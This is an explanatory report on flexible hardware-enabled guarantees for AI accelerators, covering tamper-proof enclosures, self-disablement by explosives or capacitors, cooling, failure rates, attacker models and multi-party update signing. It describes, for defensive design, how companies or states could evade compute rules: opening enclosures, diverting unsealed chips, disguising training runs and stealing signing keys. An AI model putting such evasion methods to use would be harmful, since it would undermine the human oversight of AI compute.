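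Physical destruction has been tested to some extent, though with a different material. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk, describes trials of commercial detonators on Nvidia P100 accelerators, with flexHEG as one intended use. The trials support the idea that a small charge can destroy an accelerator, but the result depended heavily on where the charge sat. Some arrangements pulverised the chip, while others left it intact. The work required permits and licensed explosives specialists, and a containment that people could handle and ship without a licence had yet to be developed.

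Petrie and Aarne added a simpler method in 2025. Large capacitors would charge during normal operation and, after an alarm, discharge into critical parts of the chip at a destructive voltage. This needs some extra circuitry but no change to the accelerator chip, so it is a good candidate for existing hardware. The electrical hazard is probably easier to manage than a fire. They give no test results. An important question is where the damage would occur, because a surge that burned out only the board's power circuits would leave a chip that a skilled workshop might be able to revive.

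The method best suited to permanent, distributed disablement requires the accelerator's designer to cooperate. There was little evidence that the two methods that avoid a redesign would work for this purpose.

### The 18 objectives

Petrie and colleagues listed ten properties that a complete system should have, along with eight practical constraints, and assessed their own design against all of them.

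| Objective | Judged possible or likely | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General-purpose rule checking | Standard processors suffice | |
| 2. Authorised updates | Possible with signatures from several parties | Unusual cases |
| 3. Access to accelerator data | Likely for instructions and communications | How far to trust memory and usage readings |
| 4. Control of the accelerator | Possible by blocking data or throttling power | |
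| 5. Security against non-invasive attacks | | Depends on the implementation |
| 6. Security against physical tampering | Existing enclosures can likely be adapted | Resistance to nation-states |
| 7. Secure clock | Battery and sensors also protect the clock | |
| 8. Protection of secrets | Keys erased after tampering | |
| 9. Encrypted communication | Enough hardware can likely be added | |
| 10. Verifiable integrity | Potentially possible with open designs | |
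| 11. Cooling | Enclosures can likely be adapted | Which design costs least security |
| 12. Manufacture at scale within 2–4 years | Likely, using known techniques | |
| 13. Low cost | Cheap processor likely; no major reason to expect a costly enclosure | Depends on the design |
| 14. Efficiency | Encryption takes about 3 per cent | |
| 15. No attack that works on many devices | Standard protection for signing keys | Sensors that resist such attacks |
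| 16. Few false alarms | | Depends on calibration; needs thorough testing |
| 17. Maintenance | Faulty accelerators swapped as now | |
| 18. Fit with data centres | Little impact if it fits existing servers | More work needed |

Most of the confident answers concern the guarantee processor, while the open questions are mainly about the enclosure, including whether it can be secure enough to meet the memo's requirement. Petrie and colleagues thought the best enclosures were very difficult to get around, but did not know whether a nation-state could do it or what each device would cost to open. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne were more pessimistic, judging that nation-states could likely compromise the best existing enclosures, which would mean that none met the memo's requirement. The cost per device remained hard to estimate.

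The more modest goal of making attacks too expensive might still be achievable. If opening a housing without destroying the accelerator cost 50,000 dollars (an invented figure), unlocking 16,000 accelerators would cost 800 million dollars. That would deter most companies. A state that believed its security depended on the chips might pay, particularly if it could not buy unrestricted ones elsewhere, and the cost per chip would presumably fall as its technicians gained practice.

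Petrie and colleagues cite IBM's 4769 card as an example of FIPS 140-3 Level 4, but NIST certified the card at that level under FIPS 140-2, an older and less demanding standard (Certificate #4079).

False alarms are a much bigger problem when the response destroys the hardware. A rate of one per thousand devices a year would ruin 100 accelerators annually in a fleet of 100,000. The radio experiment is little help in estimating the real rate, because Staat and colleagues had only ten days of data from one server and set the threshold afterwards so that no legitimate measurement would count as tampering. Temperature could also cause false alarms. Immler and colleagues note that IBM specified its 4765 card for use only between 10 and 35 degrees Celsius, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that accelerators get hot enough to affect sensor calibration. A cooling failure might therefore set off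 many enclosures at once.

The interim report is optimistic about the cost of each part but more cautious about the whole. It expresses confidence that some version of flexHEG is technically feasible, but calls for more research on whether it could be secure enough without affecting price and performance too much. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne guessed that buyers might tolerate cost increases of 1 to 2 per cent in typical circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. Past production of enclosures is less reassuring than the table suggests. Immler and colleagues describe the mesh approach as formerly widespread but discontinued, and warn that specialised manufacturing can leave buyers dependent on a single supplier.

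### One accelerator, and a separate processor

Petrie and colleagues considered alternatives including new firmware for existing chips, a bolt-on device that measures power use, and a server-sized housing around a whole group of accelerators. They put a mechanism on every accelerator because it was the simplest way to make sure each one followed the rules. Accelerators fail often, and if each has its own housing, a data centre can replace a faulty one as it does now. An attacker who defeats one housing gains only one accelerator. Larger housings would probably be quicker to design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) later allowed several accelerators to share an enclosure and a guarantee processor.

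The main reason for using a separate guarantee processor is trust. Accelerator designs are trade secrets, so a foreign government has no good way to check a monitoring circuit inside one. A separate chip can have a published design, which auditors could compare with scans of randomly chosen samples. Petrie and colleagues also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting only on results that at least two agree on. This would protect against a backdoor in one processor, although Petrie and colleagues concede that a compromised processor might be used for sabotage. A separate chip also disrupts the accelerator's design less and can work with several accelerator models. Dalrymple gave a more practical reason in 2025, saying the team had expected to demonstrate the idea on an existing Nvidia processor. In a future chip, the guarantee processor could be an isolated part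 of the same silicon.

The separation has what the interim report calls a major potential downside. Before assembly, the accelerator is an ordinary chip with no restrictions, so someone who diverts a shipment between the chip factory and the plant that seals the housings gets working accelerators without having to defeat any sensors. Petrie and Aarne point out that this kind of diversion would be harder if the monitoring circuit were on the same silicon, because the factory would make both together.

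One remedy, which Petrie and colleagues mention in a footnote, is to pair the two chips cryptographically so that the accelerator cannot run without its particular guarantee processor. But the accelerator would then have to enforce the pairing itself, so outsiders would again have to trust part of a secret design. The memo leaves the security of the assembly chain out of its scope. The interim report does not work out the details either, but says random inspections and other monitoring should be able to make the chain secure enough. The factories would therefore still need monitoring, even if the data centres did not need inspections.

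## April 2025: choosing the enclosure's size, materials and cooling

Petrie and colleagues proposed a separate enclosure for each accelerator. Eight months later, in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne left the size open because the sizes that would be quickest to deploy are also the hardest to keep shut for years. They note that, at the extreme, the enclosure could be an entire data centre.

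### From one chip to a building

The table sets out the trade-offs, using Nvidia's NVL72 rack for most of the numbers.

| Boundary | Speed of deployment | Attack surface | Maintenance | Accelerators exposed per breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Slowest, because the chip maker has to build it in | Smallest | Swap the chip with its housing | 1 |
| Board | Slow, because it must fit each model | Small | Swap the board with its housing | 1, or 2 on an NVL72 board |
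| Tray | Faster, especially at standard dimensions | Larger, with gaps for cables and cooling | Ordinary processors and network controllers also fail inside | 4, or 8 in many other servers |
| Rack | Faster still | Several square metres of wall | Something inside fails in most years | 72 |
| Data centre | Probably fastest, using existing walls and cameras | Every entrance, and everyone who works there | Technicians work inside the boundary | Thousands |

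Large housings are quicker mainly because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. The NVL72 follows MGX, an open standard for the dimensions of racks and trays, and a housing built to those dimensions might also fit later models. The smallest housing would enclose only the bare chip. The chip maker would have to add it during manufacture, which takes longer but leaves less opportunity to divert unprotected chips. Altering the logic inside would probably require advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam. Petrie and Aarne would still put a larger enclosure around the chip to make it harder to bring such tools within reach.

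Breaching a large housing also gives the attacker access to more accelerators. If breaching each housing cost 50,000 dollars, an invented figure, unlocking 16,000 accelerators would cost about 11 million dollars in racks of 72 and 800 million in individual housings. A rack might well cost more to open than an individual housing, but it would have to cost 72 times as much to remove the attacker's saving. Petrie and Aarne instead expect a larger surface to have more room for flaws.

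Large housings, however, make inspection easier. Checking 50 of 16,000 individual housings gives only about a 5 per cent chance of catching a company that has opened 16. With racks, the company needs to open only one rack, but 50 inspections cover more than a fifth of the racks, and checking every rack becomes realistic. Racks therefore suit tamper evidence better than self-disablement, where a single false alarm would destroy 72 accelerators.

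Size also limits the choice of material. If the tracks and the gaps between them were each 0.15 millimetres wide, using the track width in the payment-industry standard, one layer of mesh around a rack 60 centimetres wide, 1.1 metres deep and 2.2 metres tall would need about 29 kilometres of track. A break anywhere in it could set off the alarm. A mesh looks more plausible around a board, or perhaps a tray.

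For tamper evidence, Petrie and Aarne propose starting with seals, locks and cameras, which data centres typically already have. They acknowledge that people have apparently defeated some Cold War seals. Defeating the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing would be harder, particularly if designers combined several kinds of protection.

Rack-sized metal enclosures also have a use in ordinary security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for protecting AI systems against nation-states, calls for shielded racks around some of the systems that process sensitive models. The shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, to keep spies from learning anything from the equipment's electromagnetic emissions. But the owner of such a rack, like the owner of a payment module, wants the protection to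 work and can let its own technicians open the door.

### How often someone would have to open it

Suppose each accelerator has a probability p of developing a fault in a given year that requires someone to open its housing. If faults occur independently, the probability that a housing of n accelerators needs opening at least once that year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Finding p is the hard part, because operators of large clusters mostly publish counts of interruptions. Meta's Llama 3 run, which Petrie and Aarne cite, had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 accelerators, or about 19 a year per 100 accelerators. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer Meta figure of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, for a recurring job on about 32,000 accelerators. At eight accelerators to a server, that is about 10 a year per 100 accelerators.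 Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failure events in 55 days among 504 of Nvidia's more recent B200 accelerators, or about 22 a year per 100.

None of these can serve as p. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the newer interruptions to hardware, but a hardware fault may need only a restart. Lablup lists error codes that call for restarting the program, resetting the accelerator or rebooting the server. An operator could do all three without opening the enclosure if the designer provided the right connections. The same server can also cause several interruptions. In Meta's data, 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from seven servers.

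Estimates of the share of failures that a restart can fix differ widely. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites 22.7 per cent across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73 per cent in a study of 256 accelerators. Some of the remaining failures need only a reset, not a repair.

Data from a much smaller cluster separate restarts from replacements most clearly. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 of Nvidia's old V100 accelerators. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a restart or reboot. The other eight required replacing five ordinary processors, two network controllers and one accelerator. The value of p is therefore 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent, if the housing contains only accelerators, and 8/128, or 6.25 per cent, if it also contains the processors and network controllers, as a sealed tray would.

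The V100 is several generations old, and a single accelerator failure is weak evidence, compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 4 per cent. A third value comes from the memory of newer chips. When a row of an H100's memory fails, the chip substitutes a spare row, which is called row remapping. If no suitable spare is left, the repair fails, and Nvidia's *RMA Policy* makes the accelerator eligible for replacement once a diagnostic tool confirms the failure. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, counted eight failed repairs among 608 H100s in 146 days. If each was on a different chip, the annual rate for this fault alone is 3.3 per cent.

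| Fault counted | 1 accelerator (p) | 8 accelerators | 72 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 accelerator replaced | 0.8% | 6% | 43% |
| H100 memory repair failed | 3.3% | 23% | 91% |
| Any device replaced in the V100 cluster | 6.25% | 40% | 99% |

On any of these figures, a rack that nobody may open for several years is unrealistic without some allowance for failures. At the H100 rate, even a tray of eight has about a 66 per cent chance of needing attention within four years. Discarding a housing at the first fault would also be wasteful. An owner of 16,000 accelerators would discard about 530 in the first year if each had its own housing, and nearly 3,800, most of them in working order, if they were housed in trays of eight.

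The true figures could be higher. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a machine in Google's data centres has more than 100 replaceable parts, and that technicians fix many faults by unplugging a part and putting it back. If the machine then fails its tests, they try something else, so one fault can require several openings. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the H100 study, explains that an accelerator that drops off its server's data bus often has a loose connection. Counts of replaced devices leave out repairs that only reseat a part. *ReviveMoE* (2026) relays a worse experience at IBM, with hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month and many faults that only the vendor could repair.

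In the earlier version of the H100 study, most of the severe memory errors appeared during initial testing and came from a few chips. A manufacturer might therefore avoid some faults by running the accelerators hard for some weeks before closing the housing. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can also switch to a spare memory channel, if one is available, when a section of memory keeps failing. Faults probably cluster more than the formula assumes. At Lablup's site, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators withheld a server from large jobs. If so, most housings would stay healthy for longer than the table implies, while a few would need repeated attention.

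The alternative is to let people open the enclosure under supervision. Petrie and Aarne suggest access procedures that would stop someone from tampering under cover of a repair. Supervised opening is easier with a tamper-evident enclosure, which an inspector can reseal, than with one that destroys its contents when opened. They would prefer never to reopen an enclosure, and they list how often accelerators need maintenance, and how far that could be reduced, among the open questions to investigate.

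### Spare accelerators inside

For large enclosures, they propose sealing in more accelerators than the owner needs, much as solid-state drives include extra memory to take over from regions that wear out.

Suppose a sealed NVL72 rack uses 64 of its accelerators and keeps eight in reserve. If all 72, including the spares, fail at the H100 rate of 3.3 per cent a year, the reserve has about a 96 per cent chance of lasting two years and about a 44 per cent chance of lasting four. The owner also has to buy 12.5 per cent more accelerators than it uses, well above the 5 per cent cost increase that Petrie and Aarne guessed buyers might accept to satisfy regulations. Power supplies and network switches would also need spares.

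How easily a spare can take over depends on the network. In the NVL72, every accelerator connects to a set of central switches, so traffic between two accelerators never passes through a third. If one fails, the switches can send its traffic to a spare. Google's TPU accelerators form a grid in which each chip connects to its neighbours, and data may cross several chips on the way. Other chips' traffic has to go around a failed chip, and a spare at the edge of the grid is in the wrong position to replace it. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne expect over-provisioning to be simpler in the NVL72.

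Software must also handle the loss of accelerators. To use the fast links inside a rack, developers often split each layer of a model across the accelerators, a method called tensor parallelism. One failure can then stop the whole group. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* that, with groups of 64, a training job's throughput can fall by nearly 10 per cent when 0.1 per cent of accelerators are out of action. A job using 32,000 accelerators would need about 2,500 spares to avoid any loss of throughput.

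Arfeen and colleagues propose letting a group of accelerators keep running at reduced capacity after some of them fail. If two accelerators in a group of 64 fail, the software divides the model's layers among the remaining 62 and gives the group slightly less data to process. In simulations, this held the performance loss to about 3 per cent, even with many failures. They assumed repairs would take three to five days, but the method might also let a sealed rack run for years with failed accelerators inside. Giving the working accelerators in a damaged group more power could reduce the loss to below 1 per cent, though a sealed rack's cooling system would have to remove the extra heat from those particular chips.

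### Heat through a copper wall

Cryptographic cards can sit behind several layers of plastic because they use little power. Petrie and colleagues made a rough calculation in 2024 of what happens with an accelerator. They imagined a copper wall 2 centimetres thick, with the chip pressed against one side and the cooling on the other. For heat that flows straight through, the temperature difference between the two sides is

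power × thickness / (conductivity × area).

Copper has a thermal conductivity of 401 watts per metre per degree. A 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres would be about 42 degrees Celsius hotter than the outside of the copper wall. If the outside stays at 20 degrees, the chip reaches about 62 degrees.

The B200, which Petrie and Aarne use as their example in 2025, gives off up to 1,200 watts. It has two pieces of silicon side by side, each close to the largest that current lithography machines can print in one exposure, 26 by 33 millimetres. If their combined area is roughly 1,600 square millimetres, the temperature difference is about 37 degrees, slightly less than for the older chip, because the B200 has about twice the area through which to lose heat. Two pieces of the maximum size would give 35 degrees. Changing only the power in the formula would give 73 degrees, which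 is wrong because it leaves out the second piece of silicon.

The formula leaves out some effects that would lower the chip's temperature and others that would raise it. It treats the copper as a column as wide as the chip, but in a real wall the heat would also spread sideways, which lowers the temperature. The memory beside the processor also lowers it by giving off part of the heat through its own surface. However, every joint between chip, wall and cooler adds resistance, and some parts of a chip run hotter than others. The outside of the wall will also be warmer than the room or the coolant. If it were at 40 degrees, the B200 would reach about 77.

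The most important omission is the sensor, since solid copper cannot detect a drill. The mesh around IBM's card is on a polymer sheet, and polymers typically conduct heat at around 0.2 watts per metre per degree, about 2,000 times less than copper. By the same formula, a 0.1-millimetre polymer layer between a B200 and its cooler would cause a temperature difference of about 375 degrees, which would destroy the chip. So the designer has to find a sensing layer that conducts heat well or keep the sensor out of the heat's path.

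### Four ways to cool a sealed accelerator

One possibility is to put the boundary between the chip and the cold plate, the metal block through which coolant flows in a liquid-cooled server. The cold plate and pipes stay outside, where technicians can reach them, and only heat, power and data have to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne say only that this layer would have to be very thin and very thermally conductive. A ceramic such as aluminium nitride might work. It insulates electrically but conducts heat at roughly 170 watts per metre per degree, so half a millimetre would add only about 2 degrees. It could in principle carry conductive tracks, but it is brittle and might crack when pressed between the chip and a heavy cold plate, setting off the alarm.

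The other designs put the cooler inside the enclosure too. The heat then has to cross the boundary further out, where there is more room, but air or liquid usually has to flow through the boundary to carry it.

Removing 4,800 watts of heat from a tray of four B200s by air cooling takes about 400 litres of air a second if the air warms by 10 degrees. Ordinary vents large enough for that flow would leave plenty of room for a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metallised foam, a sponge-like material with a metal coating. Air can pass through the pores, but there is no straight path for a tool or line of sight to the electronics. An antenna inside would sense the foam's shape by radio, and pushing something through the foam would change the signal.

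The foam idea depends on the least proven sensing method. Fans and temperature changes disturbed the signal in the radio experiment by Staat and colleagues, and dust collecting in the foam might change the signal further over the years. Foam also obstructs the air, which is why Petrie and colleagues mention high-pressure airflow. Even without foam, air-cooled trays are taller than liquid-cooled ones, so fewer fit in a rack, and the longer cables between accelerators cost more and add delay.

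Liquid cooling needs much smaller openings. About a tenth of a litre of water a second, warming by 10 degrees, would remove the same 4,800 watts, and a pair of ordinary pipes can carry that flow. The simplest design runs the pipes straight through the wall to the cold plates. An attacker could disconnect a pipe outside the enclosure and try to push a tool through it, so Petrie and Aarne would add a barrier, similar to the foam, that lets only liquid pass. A barrier with fine pores might clog and block the pipe, and the accelerators it cools would soon overheat.

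A closed cooling loop avoids an opening in the enclosure, because no pipe leads from the outside to the electronics. Coolant circulates between the chips and a heat exchanger built into the wall, which passes the heat through metal to a second liquid outside. This adds a temperature step, since the inner coolant has to be warmer than the outer one, and it requires a pump that keeps working inside a housing nobody is supposed to open. The risk of failure may be small, as cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions that Meta recorded in its job on 32,000 accelerators, but technicians could service those cooling systems, unlike a sealed pump.

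Petrie and colleagues thought designers could probably adapt enclosures to the heat, but said specific designs still needed thermal calculations. The closed loop looks like the best fit for a sealed tray or rack, partly because the newest racks pack their accelerators so closely that they already need liquid cooling. For a board, the thin layer would take up the least space if someone can find a suitable material. Petrie and Aarne also want enclosures to work, if possible, with two-phase cooling, in which the liquid boils at the chip. Some in the industry expect two-phase cooling to come next.

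### A wall that generates the key

An enclosure based on a physically unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery. A PUF derives a key from manufacturing irregularities, usually in a circuit on the chip. Here they would be in the enclosure's wall, for instance in the electrical properties of a mesh embedded in it. When the accelerator powers on, a circuit measures the mesh and calculates the key from the result. Drilling through the wall while the accelerator is off changes the mesh, so the calculation no longer gives the right key.

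Petrie and Aarne describe this as a mixture of tamper evidence and tamper response. Without its key, the device can no longer sign attestations or decrypt its stored data, so the damage becomes apparent as soon as someone requests a signed report. A legitimate repair would also destroy the key, and a trusted party would then have to register a new one.

The first weakness is that generating the key may take seconds, against about a millisecond for active sensing. An attacker who breaks in while the accelerator is running, with the key already in use, might finish before the next measurement. Petrie and Aarne would therefore pair the PUF with active sensors. Those sensors might not need a battery if they only have to work while the accelerator is on, because cutting the power would normally clear the key from working memory. However, an attacker could try to preserve the key by chilling the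 memory first.

The second weakness is that the key is exposed while the device uses it. Scanning the wall of an unpowered device may reveal nothing useful, but once the circuit has calculated the key, an attacker could probe the chip for it, as with any stored key. A "strong" PUF can generate many different keys, so the device need not keep reading out the same one. This only helps to a limited extent, because decrypting data requires the same key that encrypted it. A more promising defence is to arrange the wall so that nobody can reach the wires without first damaging the PUF.

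Disabling the accelerator is harder still, since the key then has to protect something the accelerator cannot run without. Petrie and Aarne suggest its firmware, or the finely tuned settings it needs to work properly. A thief with one broken accelerator would be unable to revive it, but a state with thousands could revive them all after obtaining the firmware or learning the tuning procedure just once. One disloyal employee at the manufacturer could leak either. A PUF enclosure is therefore much better suited to protecting secrets and attestations than to enforcing a treaty that one party might openly abandon.

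### Built in or added later

All of these enclosures could come with the accelerator or be added later. Petrie and Aarne think hardware built into the chip or its board would give the best security. Integration can keep the monitoring signals inside the chip and the protected surface small. But it can only be done by the chip maker, who would have to repeat the work for every type of accelerator, and chips already sold would remain unprotected. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* similarly says that buyers who want tamper protection and other security features have to tell the chip maker during the design phase, before the finished design goes to the factory.

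A retrofitted enclosure goes around accelerators that somebody else designed. It is the only option for the existing stock, and it could be particularly useful for a treaty with countries that use older or domestic chips because they are not allowed to buy Nvidia's newest ones. Petrie and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that H100s might be made tamper-evident after manufacture and given new firmware. However, the monitoring parts are separate and more weakly attached to the accelerators, so the housing has to provide almost all the protection against an attacker disconnecting them. Thieves could also divert the accelerators before anyone seals them.

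Retrofitting reduces dependence on the chip maker but does not end it. The manufacturer must still sign new firmware, and an owner who wants Nvidia to replace a faulty accelerator would normally have to send it back. Removing the accelerator from a tamper-responsive housing would ruin it, so either Nvidia would have to agree to accept sealed or deliberately disabled units, or the owner would have to bear the loss.

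Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with a tamper-evident enclosure that fits existing data centres, and suggest having an outside team try to defeat it under realistic conditions. They give tamper resistance a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect their model weights. Companies may develop the walls, sensors and cooling for this purpose. But protecting weights requires an enclosure that erases secrets when someone breaks in, and companies have no obvious reason to pay for one that also destroys their accelerators.

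## April 2025: what the enclosure must stop and what it leaves to the electronics

Depending on the attacker, an enclosure should destroy the accelerator, erase its secrets or merely show that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne describe four cases in an appendix to their technical report. These are more specific than the three contexts in the CNAS report because they also cover how many people the attacker can involve and what it hopes to gain.

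### Four attackers

In domestic oversight, the attacker is an AI company that wants to evade a regulation without anyone noticing. Any employee who knows about the evasion might report it, so the company would probably involve only a few trusted people. They might buy information about a firmware flaw, because the company could later deny knowing about it. They might also tamper with a small number of devices and report them as lost. If the company rents its accelerators from a cloud provider, its staff cannot physically reach them.

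When the chips are used to verify a treaty, the attacker is a state that cheats secretly, because a state that breaks the treaty openly leaves nothing to verify. The cheating state might assign hundreds of specialists who are used to secrecy. It may also have helped design the hardware, which would give it a chance to make the enclosure vulnerable to, for example, one particular kind of laser attack.

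Treaty enforcement is more demanding because it also has to work against an overt adversary, which can openly employ thousands of experts. In the last case, protecting model weights, the owner wants the enclosure to hold, and the attackers are outsiders or disloyal employees.

| Use | Attacker | Resources | Devices to breach | What the enclosure must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | AI company, covert | A few trusted employees | Many for a large training run | Leave evidence |
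| Treaty verification | State, covert | Perhaps hundreds of specialists, and possibly a role in the design | Many for a large training run | Leave evidence |
| Treaty enforcement | State, covert or overt | Perhaps thousands of experts | Thousands or even millions | Disable the accelerator |
| Protection of model weights | Outsiders or disloyal employees | From one insider to a foreign state | Perhaps one | Erase keys and data, and raise the alarm |

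A tamper response that disables accelerators could be used as a weapon. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might hide a trigger in another country's devices, or a fault that causes subtle errors like those the Stuxnet malware caused in Iranian centrifuges. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the overview in the same series, therefore keeps the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

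### One device or thousands

The number of devices matters because a stolen model can be copied, unlike an owner's computing power. Someone who gets the weights out of one enclosure can run them on any suitable hardware. A large model is normally spread over many accelerators, but breaking into one may still be enough to get the weights. If the devices send the weights to one another in encrypted form, an attacker with one device's keys can read everything that device is allowed to receive.

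An owner who escapes a licensing rule gains only the accelerators it has unlocked. Suppose an attempt to open a tamper-responsive enclosure succeeds 5 per cent of the time (an invented figure) and otherwise ruins the accelerator. A thief who tries 45 devices has about a 90 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁵) of opening at least one. An owner who wants to unlock 16,000 accelerators would have to try to open about 320,000. The enclosure would be nearly useless against the thief but a serious obstacle to the owner, at least until the owner's technicians improved their success rate.

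The companion report on treaties, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), points out that even a few compromised chips could be used to break a rule about fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards and takes far less computation than the original training. A rule against it therefore needs stronger protection than a limit on the size of training runs, even if the same company is the attacker in both cases.

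### Attacks on an unopened device

Petrie and Aarne list six kinds of attack, and the enclosure is the main defense against only one of them, physical tampering. It cannot detect a malformed message that arrives through an ordinary network port and tricks the guarantee processor into running the attacker's code. The processor itself has to protect against such firmware flaws, which is easier because it can be small and simple, unlike the accelerator.

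The owner can also look for work that breaks the purpose of a rule but passes the check. If the check recognises types of work from power use, memory use and communication patterns, an owner who doesn't mind failed attempts could keep adjusting a forbidden program until it passes. Petrie and Aarne prefer to have the developer's software declare each operation as it happens. The guarantee processor would recompute a random part of each result and compare it with the accelerator's answer, then use the declarations to check the rule.

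A complete record would be too large to keep on every device. At ten operations a second and a kilobyte per operation, 100,000 accelerators would add a gigabyte every second. Counting the computation that went into a model is easier, but a single running total can count the same work twice. If one accelerator does 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends its own result back, the first could add its 2,000 to the 3,000 it receives and record 5,000 instead of 3,000. The interlock therefore keeps a separate count for each accelerator and, when it receives a new log, keeps the larger figure for each. At about 28 bytes an entry, a log for a million accelerators would take up about 28 megabytes.

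An owner could evade the count by disguising the results of one training run as fresh data for another. To counter this, the guarantee processor could accept outside data only if an auditor has inspected it, or only after a delay. A delay would slow a determined owner but not stop them. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay before results can re-enter, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs with nine delays between them, or at least 27 months (Petrie and Aarne count ten delays and get 30).

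A related trick is to connect clusters that are supposed to be separate. Encrypted links prevent this as follows:

1. The owner declares which devices will communicate.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices it may send data to, or asks an outside authority to approve them.
3. It generates a random session key, encrypts it separately for each approved recipient and sends it to them.
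4. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the sender's data.

Accelerators in another cluster could then not decrypt any data that a cable carried to them. For efficiency, each sender uses the same key for all its recipients. An attacker who breaches one device can therefore read everything its partners send to it and forge messages from them. Forgery would be harder if each device occasionally signed messages with its private key.

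The secure clock makes old permissions and rules expire. If the device counts operating cycles instead, the owner could leave some accelerators idle and save their permitted time for use after a rule changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to discourage this.

### Backdoors and production

Users cannot rely on any component inside the device to reveal a weakness that the device's own designers put there. Publishing the design helps but may not be enough. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two public encryption standards. They expect weaknesses in physical defences to be even harder to find, because engineers cannot mathematically prove that a physical defence is correct, as they sometimes can with software. They therefore want rival countries to design the enclosure together, more than any other component, and to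 justify each design choice.

If the countries cannot cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own enclosure, and one could go inside the other. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give the builder every reason to make them strong. The same arrangement would not work for the guarantee processor, because a bloc that built its rival's processors could hide a way to shut down the rival's chips.

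Factories also need supervision, because a sound design doesn't help if someone alters the product. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and inspectors from each bloc at the plants, random allocation of devices to buyers, and detailed testing of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a factory slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, testers would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of picking at least one. If it slipped in only one, meant for stealing a model, the chance of picking it would be 0.1 per cent. Testers who pick an altered device must also recognise the alteration.

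### Updates that several parties sign

Attackers can also target the keys that authorise updates. Someone who stole the only signing key could issue an update that removed the rules from every device, and no enclosure would detect it. The key's legitimate holder could do the same, or impose new rules on everyone else. FlexHEG therefore requires k of n named parties to approve an update. The guarantee processor computes a hash of the new firmware, checks each signature against its list of authorised public keys, and counts each party only once. It installs the update only if at least k signatures are valid.

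If an update needs keys from three of five governments (k = 3), a thief must steal three keys, but any three governments can impose a rule on the other two. Setting k at five gives each government a veto and means a thief must steal all five keys, but a single lost key or one government's refusal could then block every update, including an urgent security repair. In general, n − k + 1 of the n parties can block an update. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a large majority for new firmware and a smaller one for adjusting a number within an agreed range. An update can also change the list of parties or the thresholds.

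Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Since devices lock when their firmware expires, a state with a veto could threaten to stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next version. This would be especially dangerous if the state had secretly bypassed the restrictions on its own chips. They therefore propose letting a smaller group, perhaps a majority, extend the life of the current version.

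If one signature is enough to grant an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old version for some of its own data centres. Attestations would reveal the old version on any device the state reports on, but not on devices it claims to have lost. Aarne and Petrie also suggest storing each party's signing key in a sealed device that numbers its signatures and does not approve conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

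### How much data to encrypt

The choice of security boundary determines how much data the device must encrypt. Petrie and Aarne estimate the work for AES-GCM, a standard method that hides data and also detects changes to it. Encryption takes about 50 operations per byte and the detection of changes about 25 more, for a total of 75. Their 2024 estimate of 60 did not include detecting changes. The share of the accelerator's computing power is

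bytes per second × 75 / operations per second.

An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, which gives these results:

| Connection | Data rate | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Processor to its memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between accelerators | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| PCIe, the link to the rest of the server | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

A boundary drawn tightly around the processor leaves the least surface to defend, but all three connections, including the one to memory, would cross it, and encrypting them would add a total overhead of about 15 per cent. Moving the memory inside reduces this to about 4 per cent, and enclosing NVLink as well reduces it to about 0.5 per cent. For a typical H100 server with eight accelerators, a housing around the server is large enough to enclose both. In an NVL72, NVLink runs from the trays to switches elsewhere in the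 rack, so a sealed tray still has to encrypt it, and only a sealed rack avoids that overhead.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The H100's quoted speed is for the multiplications used in AI, which are poorly suited to encryption. A purpose-built circuit could encrypt much more efficiently. Network cards often include such circuits, but they run at lower data rates than NVLink.

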